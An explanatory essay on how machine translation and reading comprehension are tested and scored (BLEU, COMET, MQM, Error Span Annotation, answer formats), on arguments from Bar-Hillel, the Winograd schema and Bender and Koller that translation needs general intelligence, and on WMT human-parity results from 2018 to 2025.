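# Machine translation and reading comprehension: why errors remain and what they say about timelines to human-level AI

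## What translation and reading tests ask, and how answers are scored

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text or speech from one language to another, and a reading comprehension test is a set of questions to answer from a given text. The same AI systems now do both and match people on many texts, yet they still fail on some short, simple passages that a competent human would handle easily. People draw opposite conclusions from these errors about timelines, meaning forecasts of when human-level AI (AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work) will arrive. Some see the errors as a sign that an essential ability is missing, and they often call translation "AI-complete", meaning that only a system with general human-level intelligence could solve it. Others see the errors as what remains of a nearly solved problem. Weighing these views takes some knowledge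 of what the tests contain and how translations and answers are scored.

### How a model produces a translation or an answer

Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks trained to predict text. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a long German compound may take four or five. Its input is one string, made up of an instruction ("translate into German") and the source text. From that string the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the string and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole translation y of a source x is therefore a product:

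P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Answering a question about a text works the same way, with the passage and the question in place of the source.

A model can't revise tokens it has already produced, and this can greatly limit how it finishes a sentence. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which "I've entered the burrata dimension" was translated as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". *Eingeben* means to enter in the sense of typing something in. The judges wanted *eintreten*, which takes the auxiliary *bin* rather than *habe*. The auxiliary comes near the start of the German sentence and the main verb at the end, so once the model had written *habe*, it could no longer use *eintreten* correctly, though it could still have used *betreten*, which takes *habe*. Many current models reduce this problem by first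 producing working text, where they can draft and revise before starting the final version.

### What a paragraph adds to a sentence

The right translation of a sentence often depends on the sentences around it. The Spanish *Llegó tarde* can mean that he, she or it arrived late, and a translator into English has to choose one. A translator from English into German has to choose between the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie* for "you", and a letter that switches between them halfway through is wrong even if each sentence is correct on its own.

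A translation also has to use terms consistently. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) give judges the example of a text that translates "squash" into Russian with two different vegetable names. Their example of a failure of tone is a text about modern firms that renders "apparel company" with an old-fashioned Russian phrase for ready-made clothing. They also warn judges not to demand word-for-word completeness. When an English passage repeats "gene-environment interaction" in consecutive sentences, the Russian reads better without the second mention, so the judge should not mark an omission.

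For this reason the main public test has moved to document-level translation, in which the system can use the whole text. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs this test every year on fresh texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers built the 2025 test from news, social media threads, fiction, transcripts of speech and other material, aiming for about 9,000 words of each kind. They split the documents at paragraph boundaries into segments of roughly 100 words, and judges score each segment. For news, social media and speech, the organisers kept only the documents that a program had rated hardest to translate.

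Two of their other choices guard against misleading scores. They used recent texts to limit contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. They also used only texts that people had originally written in the source language, because translated text has features of its own that distort the measurement.

For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) planned to attach instructions to each text, such as to use a formal voice, follow a glossary or keep the user's "yuhuuuuuu". Ignoring an instruction would count as a translation error.

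### Scoring by program

The oldest automatic metrics (programs that score a translation without a human judge) measure overlap with a reference translation, usually made by a human. For each length from one to four words, BLEU (2002) calculates the fraction of word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four fractions, with a penalty for output shorter than the reference.

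A sentence pair printed by Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The reference for a Czech sentence is "It was like having felt a draught from a grave", and the translation differs only in the spelling "draft". Nine of its ten single words match, seven of nine pairs, five of eight triples and three of seven runs of four. BLEU is then (9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4), or about 0.66 out of 1. One American spelling has cost a third of the score. (In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of this.)

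chrF applies the same idea to runs of characters, normally up to six long. It combines the share of the output's runs found in the reference with the share of the reference's runs found in the output. On the grave sentence the loss is smaller, since "draft" and "draught" have most of their letters in common.

Learned metrics replace the counting with a trained neural network. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such metric. In its main version, a multilingual network turns the source, the output and the reference into three vectors, s, h and r. The program computes the element-by-element products h⊙s and h⊙r and the absolute differences |h−s| and |h−r|, joins them to h and r, and passes the result to a small network that outputs one number. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the squared difference between that number and the score human judges gave the translation.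 An output can therefore score well even if its words differ from the reference's, as long as the vectors represent their meanings as similar.

Juraska and colleagues at Google built the metric MetricX-25 by training Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on WMT's archive of human judgments. It can score a translation with or without a reference. Its input includes the language variety and the kind of human score to predict. Including the variety lets the metric score "draft" differently in a text for British readers. The training data also include some deliberately bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, because real systems rarely produce enough of them to learn from.

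A general-purpose language model can also judge translations without special training. In GEMBA, a method described in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), the model is given a source segment and its translation and scores the translation from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). It scores each segment separately, and the scores are then averaged. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) applies a version of this prompt to translations from Pali, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as one panel of judges. A second panel consists mostly of the models that produced the translations, and none of them scores its own work.

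Other prompts make the model list errors first. The AutoMQM method in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) converts this list into a score, using the same weights as for errors marked by human judges.

### Scoring by people

Each of these programs has its own weaknesses, and researchers check them against human judgment. The simplest human method is direct assessment, in which a judge reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. This is quick, but it doesn't record what went wrong.

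Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, works from the errors up. The judge gives no overall score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators read each segment with the whole document in view, highlight every error, and label it with a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and so on) and a severity. A major error is a real mistake of translation or grammar, a minor one a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a matter of taste and counts for nothing. The score is then

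MQM = 5 × (major errors) + (minor errors),

and lower is better. Suppose a judge reads a translated recipe in which the salt goes in before the baking when the original has it after. That is one major error. The judge also finds a wrong article, a stiff phrase and a word too formal for its surroundings, all minor. The score is 5 × 1 + 3 = 8. If a second judge marks only two minor errors, for a score of 2, the segment gets the average, 5. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives two or three judges per segment as the usual number.

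Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems against the power to tell them apart. They also set a weight of 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse, and they let judges mark at most five errors per segment, so that no score could pass 25. Other versions of MQM differ, so a score means little without its weights. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), for example, adds a "critical" level with a weight of 10.

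An MQM score also depends on the length of the text. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues point out that if a text and its translation are both repeated, the penalty doubles even though the quality is the same, so the recipe's 8 becomes 16. Rei and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the weighted errors by sentence length. WMT instead lets the penalty keep growing on its recent long segments, where MQM scores are no longer capped at 25.

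The length problem was one reason Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA), a faster method that does not need MQM specialists. The judge marks major and minor errors without sorting them into categories. With the marks still in view, the judge then chooses a score from 0 to 100 for the segment, without using a formula. In their examples, the burrata sentence got 70, a line that had lost its speaker label got 86, and a sentence about vegetables in which "chard" was translated as the German word for lard got 17.

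WMT used ESA for most language pairs in 2025 and MQM for two. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer variant that shows several translations of the same document on one screen and describes what the scores mean. A score of 85 or more means the text needs little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision, and 20 or less means someone has to translate it again.

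### Forms of reading test

Reading tests come in a few standard forms, and a very short passage is enough to show how they differ:

*Marta had booked the noon ferry, but the morning crossing was cancelled and its passengers were moved to hers. She stood the whole way.*

In an extractive test, the system answers a question such as "Why did Marta stand?" by marking the stretch of the passage that contains the answer. Suppose the answer key is "the morning crossing was cancelled and its passengers were moved to hers", and the system marks only "its passengers were moved to hers". Its exact-match score is zero. F1, the usual more lenient measure, counts shared words and ignores articles. All 6 marked words are among the key's 11, so the F1 score is 2 × 6 / (6 + 11), or about 0.71.

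On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and random guessing earns about 25%. Evaluators determine the model's answer either by reading the text it writes or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the four option letters.

The natural answer, "because the ferry was full", appears nowhere in the passage. A free-answer test allows it, but then a person, a language model or a program that measures overlap with sample answers has to judge whether it is right. The overlap program has the same problem as BLEU.

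In a fourth form, the test taker marks claims as true or false, such as "Marta crossed on the boat she had booked". Guessing scores 50% on average, so some test makers write claims in nearly identical pairs, one true and one false, and give credit only for getting both right, which cuts the average score from guessing to 25%. Some tests also include questions that can't be answered from the passage, and the correct response is to say so.

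Test makers get a human baseline by giving people the same questions and scoring their answers by the same rule. The baseline depends heavily on who those people are. Crowd workers paid by the question, university students and subject specialists will score differently, as will native and non-native readers. The baseline also depends on how much time people have and whether they can look back at the text. A 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, so a baseline on long books requires readers who have read them in full.

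The human score also depends on how people's answers are combined. If three readers each get 80% of true-or-false questions right and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Either number could be reported as "human performance". Even careful experts rarely reach 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes and some questions are ambiguous.

### What "human parity" means

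Human parity is the claim that judges find no difference in quality between machine output and human work, on a stated test with stated judges. For reading tests, which have an answer key, it means reaching the human baseline. To test for parity in translation, researchers usually enter a human translation among the systems. Freitag and colleagues, for instance, removed the names from all the translations and showed them to each judge in a different random order. WMT reports a winning cluster, the group of top systems whose scores no other system significantly beats. If the human translation and a machine system are both in it, they have tied on that test.

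A tie of this kind can also come from too little data, because with few segments hardly any difference is statistically significant. Anyone claiming parity therefore has to report the number of segments, the statistical test, the language pair and its direction, the kind of text, and whether it was originally written in the source language. They also have to report who the judges were, how they scored, and whether they saw whole documents or single sentences.

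A comparison of machine and human translation must also describe who produced the human translation and how. A hurried freelancer and a specialist with a week to work set different standards, and the human translation may be partly machine-made. For 2026, WMT encouraged the translators who prepare its references to start from machine output and correct it, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs.

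Parity is also a claim about averages. If a translator makes two minor errors in every segment, and a system makes four major errors in one segment out of ten and none in the rest, both average an MQM score of 2. The system has reached parity on that measure, even though one in ten of its segments is so bad that no competent translator would have submitted it.

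## Arguments that good translation requires general intelligence

Decades before any system translated well, some researchers argued that no machine could do so without knowing much of what people know. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, made the classic version of this argument. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research, he called fully automatic high-quality translation an unreasonable aim. A year later he published a demonstration based on a single sentence.

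### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, uses the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. He assumes "pen" has only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator into French has to pick one, since a writing pen is a *stylo* and a playpen is a *parc*.

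Grammar doesn't settle which sense of "pen" is meant, because both are nouns that can follow "in the". The nearby words aren't enough either. Bar-Hillel imagined a program that takes "pen" to be a writing tool whenever "inkstand" is close by. It would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, though the two sentences contain the same words. A human reader knows that a toy box is much bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and that a thing can only be inside something bigger than itself, and so concludes that this pen is a playpen. The reader also assumes that the circumstances are ordinary, since in a fairy tale the box might be inside a writing pen.

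None of this knowledge is in the story. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the early research, had argued that enough surrounding text would always make a word's meaning clear. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for intelligent readers, who already know how big pens and boxes are.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to do so in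 the same circumstances as a person.

His point that translation sometimes depends on facts outside the text still stands. His conclusion that no program could use such facts has aged badly, because it rested on the methods people could imagine in 1960. A language model picks up a great deal of this knowledge while learning to predict text, and it computes an answer for each new sentence instead of looking one up. (The pen sentence itself is no longer a useful test, since textbooks and papers have been printing it with its solution for over sixty years.)

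Bar-Hillel also warned that partial success can make machine translation look closer to solved than it is. He estimated that the words of a twenty-word Russian sentence allow tens of thousands of combinations of English renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four reduces these to 3⁴ = 81. But he thought the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and that programs would never manage a few percent of it.

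He had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they occurred sometimes, he argued, anyone who promised the quality of a qualified human translator would have to employ a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's output. He was optimistic about machine translation with a post-editor, and his wider survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section on why commercial translation of this kind was attainable soon. Oettinger (1963), another researcher in the field, broadly agreed with his critique.

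### How translation came to be called AI-complete

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete". By 1987, Erik Mueller had used it in his doctoral thesis to mean that solving any one problem in artificial intelligence would solve all the others. Montalvo modelled the term on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Mathematicians prove the second condition by showing how to rewrite all those other problems as instances of this one.

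Nobody has done anything like this for translation. The usual justification is looser, and generalises the pen example: any fact about the world may be needed to translate some sentence. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, explains how to construct such sentences by finding a distinction that the target language requires but the source language leaves open, then writing a sentence in which only background knowledge settles it.

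To translate "She dropped an iron nail and a gold ring into the mercury and kept the one that floated" into French, a translator has to know that iron floats on mercury and gold sinks. "The one" becomes *celui* if it refers to the nail, which is masculine, and *celle* if it refers to the ring, which is feminine. A patient author could write a similar sentence that depends on almost any fact about law, cooking or football.

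This shows that the sentences exist, but not that they are common, and a program that guessed at random would get the mercury sentence right half the time. It also leaves out the part of the analogy that would justify the word "complete". A program that chose *celui* for the right reason would know one fact about metals, and nobody has shown how to turn that kind of skill into the ability to plan an experiment or run a business.

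### The Winograd schema test

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of problems like Bar-Hillel's. He named it after an example by Terry Winograd, a pioneer of language-understanding programs. In the example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence", and the verb determines whether "they" means the councilmen or the demonstrators.

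Winograd's councilmen example began as a point about translation. Davis recounts that in the 1970 version of Winograd's thesis, the people asking for the permit were women. In French, "they" becomes the masculine *ils* if the councilmen feared violence and the feminine *elles* if the women advocated it. Winograd later replaced the women with demonstrators, which made the sentences clearer but removed the difference between the French pronouns.

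In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain the rules and history of the test, which some of them helped build. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. Both contain a pronoun with two possible referents, and changing the wording changes which referent is correct. The best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "large". Levesque wanted to rule out shortcuts. A pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic doesn't qualify, since pills can't be pregnant. A pair about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast or so slow doesn't qualify either, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

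The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any strategy that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, succeeds 50% of the time. People score about 95%.

Davis found that 33 of the 144 schemas then in the main collection could easily become translation problems. In his example, Fred and George knock on the door of Jane and Susan's apartment, "but they did not answer", or "but they did not get an answer". French needs *elles* for the first "they" and *ils* for the second. Other languages have similar ambiguities. German *ihre Mutter* can mean "her mother" or "their mother", so if Marie found five abandoned kittens and *ihre Mutter* was dead, an English translator has to work out that it was the kittens' mother who had died.

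Translation programs of the time were far from solving these problems. In July 2016, Google Translate, Bing and Yandex all translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" into French with the masculine pronoun *ils*, though the girls were the only people in the sentence. Davis couldn't construct any English sentence that any program translated with a feminine plural pronoun. The same year, six systems entered the only competition ever held on the Winograd test. It used 60 pronoun problems from ordinary text, and the best system scored 58%.

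Language models beat the test three years later. Kocijan and colleagues report that the best score on the standard set of 273 sentences rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% by November. Researchers had trained these systems first to predict very large amounts of text and then on problems of the same type, without giving them a list of facts about trophies and suitcases. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, cites a related version of the test on which BERT, a Google model from 2018, did slightly worse than chance and the newer DeBERTa reached 96%.

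Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test had been easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had not been an adequate measure of common sense. Thirty-seven of its 273 sentences contained word associations that gave away the answer, as when a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. The subject matter was also narrow, with almost nothing on how people reason about one another's beliefs. The larger mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do the same.

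In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis that the Winograd Schema Challenge would only inspire clever brute-force techniques. Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

Readers may reasonably suspect that the test's makers changed their standard after systems met it. Julian Michael's 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus* describes a 2015 panel at which someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the test's proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the test would then not be "the test we thought it was". The essay points out that no evidence could change the mind of someone who always answers this way. Kocijan and colleagues, however, identify specific flaws. These are good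 reasons not to credit the systems of 2019 with general common sense, but they are much weaker evidence about later models.

For translation, though, it hardly matters whether the test was a good measure of common sense. A system that reliably writes *elles* where new sentences need it has translated the pronoun correctly, however it did it. Winograd and Davis offered such sentences as a test of how deeply a translation program understands. Systems can now get many of them right, but no one has settled whether these systems understand anything.

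### Learning from text alone

Bar-Hillel's machine was short of facts. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system with only text to learn from lacks something more basic, the connection between words and the world. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

which is a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and a communicative intent i, something a speaker can use the expression to get across. To understand e is to recover i. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Text contains only the expressions, so a system that reads nothing else never sees the other half of any pair, however much it reads.

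In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, A and B. The octopus knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with vague praise. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

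Bender and Koller leave open the possibility that text-trained systems could translate well. They discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated pairs. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, the surprising consequence would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Bowman argues that, under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, a system could build a rich internal model of the world from language alone, consult it for every sentence it translated, and still count as working without meaning.

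So the argument makes no clear prediction about translation quality, and its predictions about conversation are also weak. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes the claim as being that there is some test the octopus would eventually fail, and asks why a good enough learner couldn't in principle reproduce B's side of a text-only exchange. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) likewise holds that a language model can in principle come to master language much as people do.

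The stories haven't held up well as predictions either. The writer Gwern Branwen got reasonable advice about the bear from GPT-3 in 2020, after some coaxing, and current models answer such requests easily. Bender and Koller's defenders can fairly reply that the bear was meant as an illustration, and that current models learn from more than text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) goes further, with a version of the story in which the humans never notice the swap. The remaining question is whether the octopus's messages have any meaning of their own or only the meaning that A reads into them, which may matter a great deal to a philosopher but not to someone who needs a contract translated.

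Other critics reject the definition of meaning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises several of them, including Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states, relations that a model could learn from text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that language models might have what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, even if they lack reference, the link from a word to the thing it picks out. Some experiments support the idea that text contains information about the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work that maps word representations from language models onto representations from vision models closely enough to retrieve the matching visual concept.

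Two formal results make the limits of text more precise. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, an idealised version of reading endless true statements. If every expression has the same value in every context, as "2+6" does in arithmetic, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and representing each expression by the first string that has the same value.

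This no longer holds once values can change with context, as they do for variables in a program and pronouns in a sentence. In one of their constructions, a program reports whether a number n is below a limit M. A learner that has seen "true" for every number so far can't tell whether M is very large or infinite, and no finite number of questions is enough to find out. This is a limit on perfect emulation, and they make no strong claims about how it applies to human languages.

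Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how often anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning M from an utterance U without its context C. They split the uncertainty that the utterance leaves into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is ambiguity that remains even in context, and the second is what only the context can resolve. The probability p of recovering the meaning then has a ceiling,

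p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1),

where |M| is the number of possible meanings and H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability p. For *Llegó tarde*, with its three possible English pronouns, |M| is 3 and the denominator is 1. Suppose the sentence alone leaves one bit of uncertainty. The formula reduces to p ≤ H₂(p), which holds only up to about 0.77. However good the system and however much text it has read, it can't choose the right pronoun more than about 77% of the time from that sentence alone.

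A human translator who sees only that sentence faces the same ceiling. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier sentences as part of the context, so a system or a person reading the whole document recovers some of the missing information. Neither can recover information the document never contained, such as who was in the room. The person may be able to ask the author, but that advantage comes from access to the author, not from a better understanding of the text.

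### Enough, needed for perfection, or needed for professional work

People who say that translation requires general intelligence may mean that general intelligence is enough for translating, that a perfect translator would need it, or that a translator as good as a professional would need it.

Few people dispute that general intelligence is enough for good translation, in the sense that a system with the full range of human abilities could learn to translate, since people do. It would still have a lot to learn. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) lists what a translator needs to translate a novel well, including native-like command of the target language, knowledge of the author's life and background, and imagination. Plenty of intelligent bilinguals would fall short. Today's systems are not evidence for or against the claim that general intelligence is enough. People sometimes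 treat good translation as proof of general intelligence, but that doesn't follow from this claim.

The claim that perfect translation requires general intelligence has the best argument behind it. If the right translation of a sentence can depend on almost any fact, a translator who never made a mistake would have to know or be able to work out almost everything. No human translator can do that. Many professionals would have to look up whether gold floats on mercury, and some would guess. Perfection is therefore a higher standard than human level, and an imperfect system may still be as good as any person. The errors of today's systems are consistent with the claim, but they are not evidence that the systems are below human level.

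Bar-Hillel's argument depended on the claim about professional quality, because he concluded that a machine's output could not compare with a qualified translator's unless a person corrected it. Today's systems cast doubt on this claim, because they match human translators on many texts but still fall far short of most definitions of human-level AI.

The best translation systems are now general-purpose language models, which also write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Those who still believe that good translation requires general intelligence can reasonably argue that this may support their view. I think they are half right. Bar-Hillel was correct that good translation takes a vast store of everyday knowledge, and systems translated well once they had that knowledge. But that makes general ability a matter of degree, and a system can have enough of it for most professional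 translation while lacking much of what people can do.

The other reply is that parity on average can hide rare, serious errors. This is closer to Bar-Hillel's case for the post-editor, which required only that hard sentences turn up sometimes. The strength of this reply depends on how often today's systems still make such errors and how much damage the errors do. Researchers can now measure the error rate, which Bar-Hillel could only guess.

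## Blind comparisons of machine and human translators

In a blind comparison, judges rate machine and human translations of the same text without knowing which is which. Since 2018, researchers have announced several times that machines had matched professional translators in such tests. Each result depended heavily on who the judges were, how much of the text they saw and how the researchers averaged the scores.

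### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Hassan and colleagues gave the evidence in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018). They took the 2,001 sentences of WMT's 2017 news test, commissioned new translations from professionals, and had bilingual crowd workers score every version from 0 to 100 against the Chinese, one sentence at a time. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the average scores. Their best system met this standard and also beat translations by non-professionals recruited online.

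Microsoft released the translations, so others could repeat the comparison. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk did so in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They showed professional translators the machine and human versions side by side and asked them to pick the better one or declare a tie. The translators saw single sentences in one condition and whole articles in the other.

Asked which version better conveyed the Chinese, the translators chose the machine's for 50% of single sentences and the human's for 41%, a gap small enough to be chance. But for whole articles, they chose the human version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. Asked which version read better as English, they preferred the human one for both sentences (51% to 32%) and articles (50% to 22%).

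One of the articles shows how this can happen. It concerns a service on the Chinese app WeChat for getting a badly parked car moved. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" every time. The machine gave it three different names, one of which replaced WeChat with Twitter. A judge who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that the name keeps changing. (Whether judges reliably notice such things even with the whole document in view is a separate matter, which later experiments have tested.)

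Toral, Castilho and colleagues described another problem in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English for an earlier test, so Microsoft's system was in effect translating them back. This is easier than translating original writing, because translated text tends to be simpler and to keep some of the structure of the language it came from. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations did better.

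The study also compared professional translators with non-experts as judges. The professionals agreed with one another more and separated human from machine output more clearly. The human translations had significant problems too, so Microsoft's system had matched a lower standard than the word "professional" suggests.

Crowd workers and professionals disagreed again two years later. In WMT's 2020 round, crowd workers and other non-specialists rated some systems as good as or better than human translators. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the leading English-German and Chinese-English systems from that round, the human translations scored clearly better.

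Better judging methods didn't always favour the human translators, though. In *Transforming Machine Translation* (2020), Popel and colleagues had judges who could see the surrounding text compare English-to-Czech news translations by a system called CUBBITT with those by a professional agency. The judges rated the system's translations as significantly more faithful to the meaning and the agency's as more fluent.

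### WMT's results in 2024 and 2025

By 2024 the yearly WMT test had dealt with the main complaints from 2018. Its judges were professionals who could see the context, and all its texts were originally written in the source language. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translation was in the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs. From English to Spanish, the best machine output was close to flawless.

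The organisers decided that their texts had become too easy and made the 2025 test harder. They limited the English news to opinion pieces, because these use a more complex style than event reports. The social media texts were threads from Mastodon, and the speech came from YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds. A program rated the documents for difficulty by predicting from the source text alone how well systems would translate them. The organisers tested 60 systems, including 36 submitted by participants and 24 that the organisers collected from language models and online translation services.

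Kocmi and colleagues found that this time the human translation was in the winning cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs. It either tied with the best systems or beat them all in those six, while at least one machine beat the professional translator in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the strongest system and was in the winning cluster in 14 pairs.

The drop from 7 of 11 to 6 of 15 doesn't measure a year's progress, since both the texts and the languages changed. Choosing texts that were hard for machines didn't restore the human lead, possibly in part because hard texts are hard for people as well. Tom Kocmi, who leads the organisers, told the trade publication Slator that WMT's human translators contend with fatigue and time pressure and may not start from machine output, as many working translators now do. He considers claims of human parity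 unreliable.

Speech was the hardest category in 2025, most likely because a speech recognition program produced the transcripts and made mistakes. Participants could also use the audio, but systems that relied on the transcripts inherited the errors. The people who translated the Czech clips into German and Ukrainian first corrected the transcripts against the videos, so for those languages the human and machine translators didn't start from the same text. A poor score on speech may therefore mean that a system made mistakes in recognizing the speech or relied on a faulty transcript, rather than that it translated badly.

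Literary texts were the easiest category, but the organisers had too little literary material to filter it for difficulty. The score for ordinary literary texts was therefore compared with scores for the hardest examples of other kinds, so the result may not contradict the common view that machines will master literary translation last.

The literary material also had very little variety. The English part was the first two chapters of one amateur story, posted in April 2025 on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. The organisers chose it partly for its narrative quality and recent date. Its 85 segments share one author, plot and style, so we can infer little from them about how well systems would translate Joyce or even another amateur. The Japanese part was two stories that Yamamoto Shūgorō published in 1938 and 1942.

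Quality also varied a great deal by language. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 2026 round, used the 2025 judgments for seven language pairs to find the translation of each paragraph that the judges had liked best. These translations averaged 98.9 out of 100 from English into simplified Chinese, 98.7 from Czech into German and 98.4 from English into Japanese, but 88.9 for Estonian and 83.4 for Icelandic. These averages overstate the quality of any one system, because no single system produced the best version of every paragraph. Scores are also not strictly comparable between languages, because the judges were different. Even so, a reader of Icelandic probably had noticeably worse translations to choose from than a reader of Chinese.

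The 2025 round also introduced translation from English into Bhojpuri, spoken mainly in India and Nepal, and into Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Both are low-resource languages, meaning there is little digital text to train on. A system can win in such a language by doing better than its rivals, even if no reader would accept its translation, so 14 wins don't show that the output is good in 14 languages.

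### Professional translators with more time

In the 2024 round, WMT's judges spent a median of 34 seconds on each translated segment, which is little time to read a source text, read its translation, and find a subtle change of meaning. Popov and colleagues wanted to know what the judges were missing. They selected the human translation and the seven highest-rated systems from the English-Russian part of the 2024 test. They then hired 13 professional translators with relevant degrees and industry experience, who had passed a test that required checking facts and context, followed by an interview.

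The translators took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment, about eleven times as long as WMT's judges. On news, the median was 14.39 minutes. The translators found an average of 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's judges. They marked 90% of the errors that WMT's judges had marked, but the judges had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found.

Popov and colleagues also changed the scoring method, giving the translators five levels of severity instead of two. To find out how much of the difference came from the method, they had a second group judge the same segments with WMT's method. These judges were native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily any translation experience. They averaged 2.46 minutes and 3.34 errors per segment, five times as many errors as WMT's judges found. The scoring method therefore can't account for most of the gap, which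 probably comes from time, training and the choice of judges.

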